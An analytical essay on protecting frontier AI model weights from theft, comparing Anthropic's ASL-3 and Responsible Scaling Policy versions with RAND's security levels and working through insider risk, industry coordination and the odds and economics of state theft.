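Anthropic (2026) lists the controls it planned for ASL-3, its own safeguards standard, which is different from RAND's SL3. The controls include temporary rather than permanent access to weights, approval by several people, fake weights as bait, and regular searches for listening devices. Many of them closely resemble RAND's recommendations for SL3.

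ASL-3 falls short of SL3 in its protection against insiders. SL3 is meant to stop them, but in May 2025 Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the people ASL-3 has to stop. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the reasoning, which was that the danger at that level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that they were more likely to do so by getting around the public version's safeguards than by stealing the weights. This is plausible, but a single insider who posted the weights online would also give them to a large number of people, as the LLaMA leak showed.

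### What developers have promised

Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). For each dangerous capability, it separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
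| Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones | At least ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly SL4 |
| Automates AI research or dramatically speeds it up | Ambitious security research; records of all critical development work, which AI checks for threats | Roughly SL4, aimed at even the most capable states |

None of the policy's thresholds is about hacking, although Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The recommendation for automated research also seems too low for its purpose. Anthropic wants the industry to stop even teams backed by the most capable states, but RAND designed SL4 to stop those states' standard operations, not their top-priority ones. The policy does allow for stronger protection, because it sets the requirement by the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible international safety agreement. Countries that joined such an agreement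 would not have to guard against theft by each other.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still ruled out training or deploying potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic stopped making this promise unconditionally in its February 2026 rewrite, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

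Version 3.4 instead makes Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as long as necessary to contain the risk. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will match them or wait until it can. It has no binding commitment for the case in which a competitor is close behind and has weak protections, which may well be the most likely case because the leading American companies are so close together.

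Other parts of the policy have become stricter. Anthropic now has to publish regular risk reports, and it must get an outside review if a report leaves out important information and covers a model that can automate AI research. By April 2026 it had launched its ambitious security research projects. It can also go further than the policy requires, as it did with the six-week delay. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) ("Anthropic has activated part of its safety framework ahead of its stock market listing") cited a Financial Times report that part of the policy had come into force.

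The early-2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised less security. Nevo points out that DeepMind planned only SL2, which would not stop a criminal syndicate or an insider, for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI did not commit to concrete security measures even for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. Either company may have tightened its plans since then.

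### Absolute capability or lead over open models?

The table bases protection partly on how far a model is ahead of those anyone can download, because securing a model's weights protects nobody once an equivalent is freely available. The model is still dangerous then, but defenders have to reduce the danger in other ways, such as fixing software vulnerabilities or controlling the materials needed to make weapons.

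The existence of an equivalent model is a much weaker reason to spend less on security when that equivalent is another company's closed model. A thief would still have to steal one of them, and every company could use the others' models to excuse its own weak security. Suppose a state tries to steal similar models from three developers, with an independent 30% chance of success against each. It gets at least one model 66% of the time. If one developer cuts its own risk to 5%, the state's chance of getting a model falls only to 53%, but if all three do so, it falls to 14%.

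This supports Anthropic's view that the industry has to act together, but it also shows how each developer could decide that its own security barely matters. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi sums up this kind of excuse as "you should see the other guy". As a partial check, Anthropic's policy requires the company's board and its independent trust to both approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that others are just as risky.

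A sensible rule would set the level of protection by what the model can do, and end that protection once an open-weight model can do the same. A competitor's closed model with the same capabilities would not be a reason to end it.

Thiergart offers a different reason to keep strong security even if China catches up. When two countries are level and both use AI to automate research, each has more to gain from sabotaging the other's models. The victim might need weeks or months to recover, and by then it could have lost the race for good. Isolated networks and strict checks on code would help against sabotage as well as theft, so SL5 could be worth having even for a developer with no lead to protect.

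### Can anyone keep out a top-priority operation?

One way to define success at SL5 is an 80% to 90% chance of keeping the weights safe from one of the most capable states for two years. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about what this would take. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

The pessimists have a strong case. A model that people use can't be completely isolated. RAND's SL5 measures include "strict limitation of external connections to the completely isolated network", so some connections would remain. Companies may also reject the most burdensome measures, adopt weaker ones and still call the result SL5.

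Adding layers of protection is not enough if an attacker can bypass them all. If eight independent layers each stop half of the attacks that reach them, only 0.4% get through. But if there is a 15% chance that the attacker can get around every layer, for instance by bribing an engineer or tampering with a chip, the overall chance of theft is still about 15%. RAND warns that extra protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere.

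A developer may not need to protect any one model for two years. If the chance of theft is 2% each month, the chance of losing the weights is 38% over two years, but 20% over the 11 months before a free equivalent of the research model appears. The shorter period helps less if the developer has a series of such models, because an intruder who gets in during the second year can take the newest one.

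An imperfect defence can still deter the state. At a 20% chance of success, stealing the research model has an expected gain of $1.2 billion, slightly more than the $1.07 billion it costs. At 10%, the expected gain is $600 million, so the operation would lose money on average. Raising protection from 80% to 90% could therefore stop the state from trying. A state that would gain $20 billion from a successful theft would try in either case, and the developer could only make the theft slower, more expensive and less likely to succeed.
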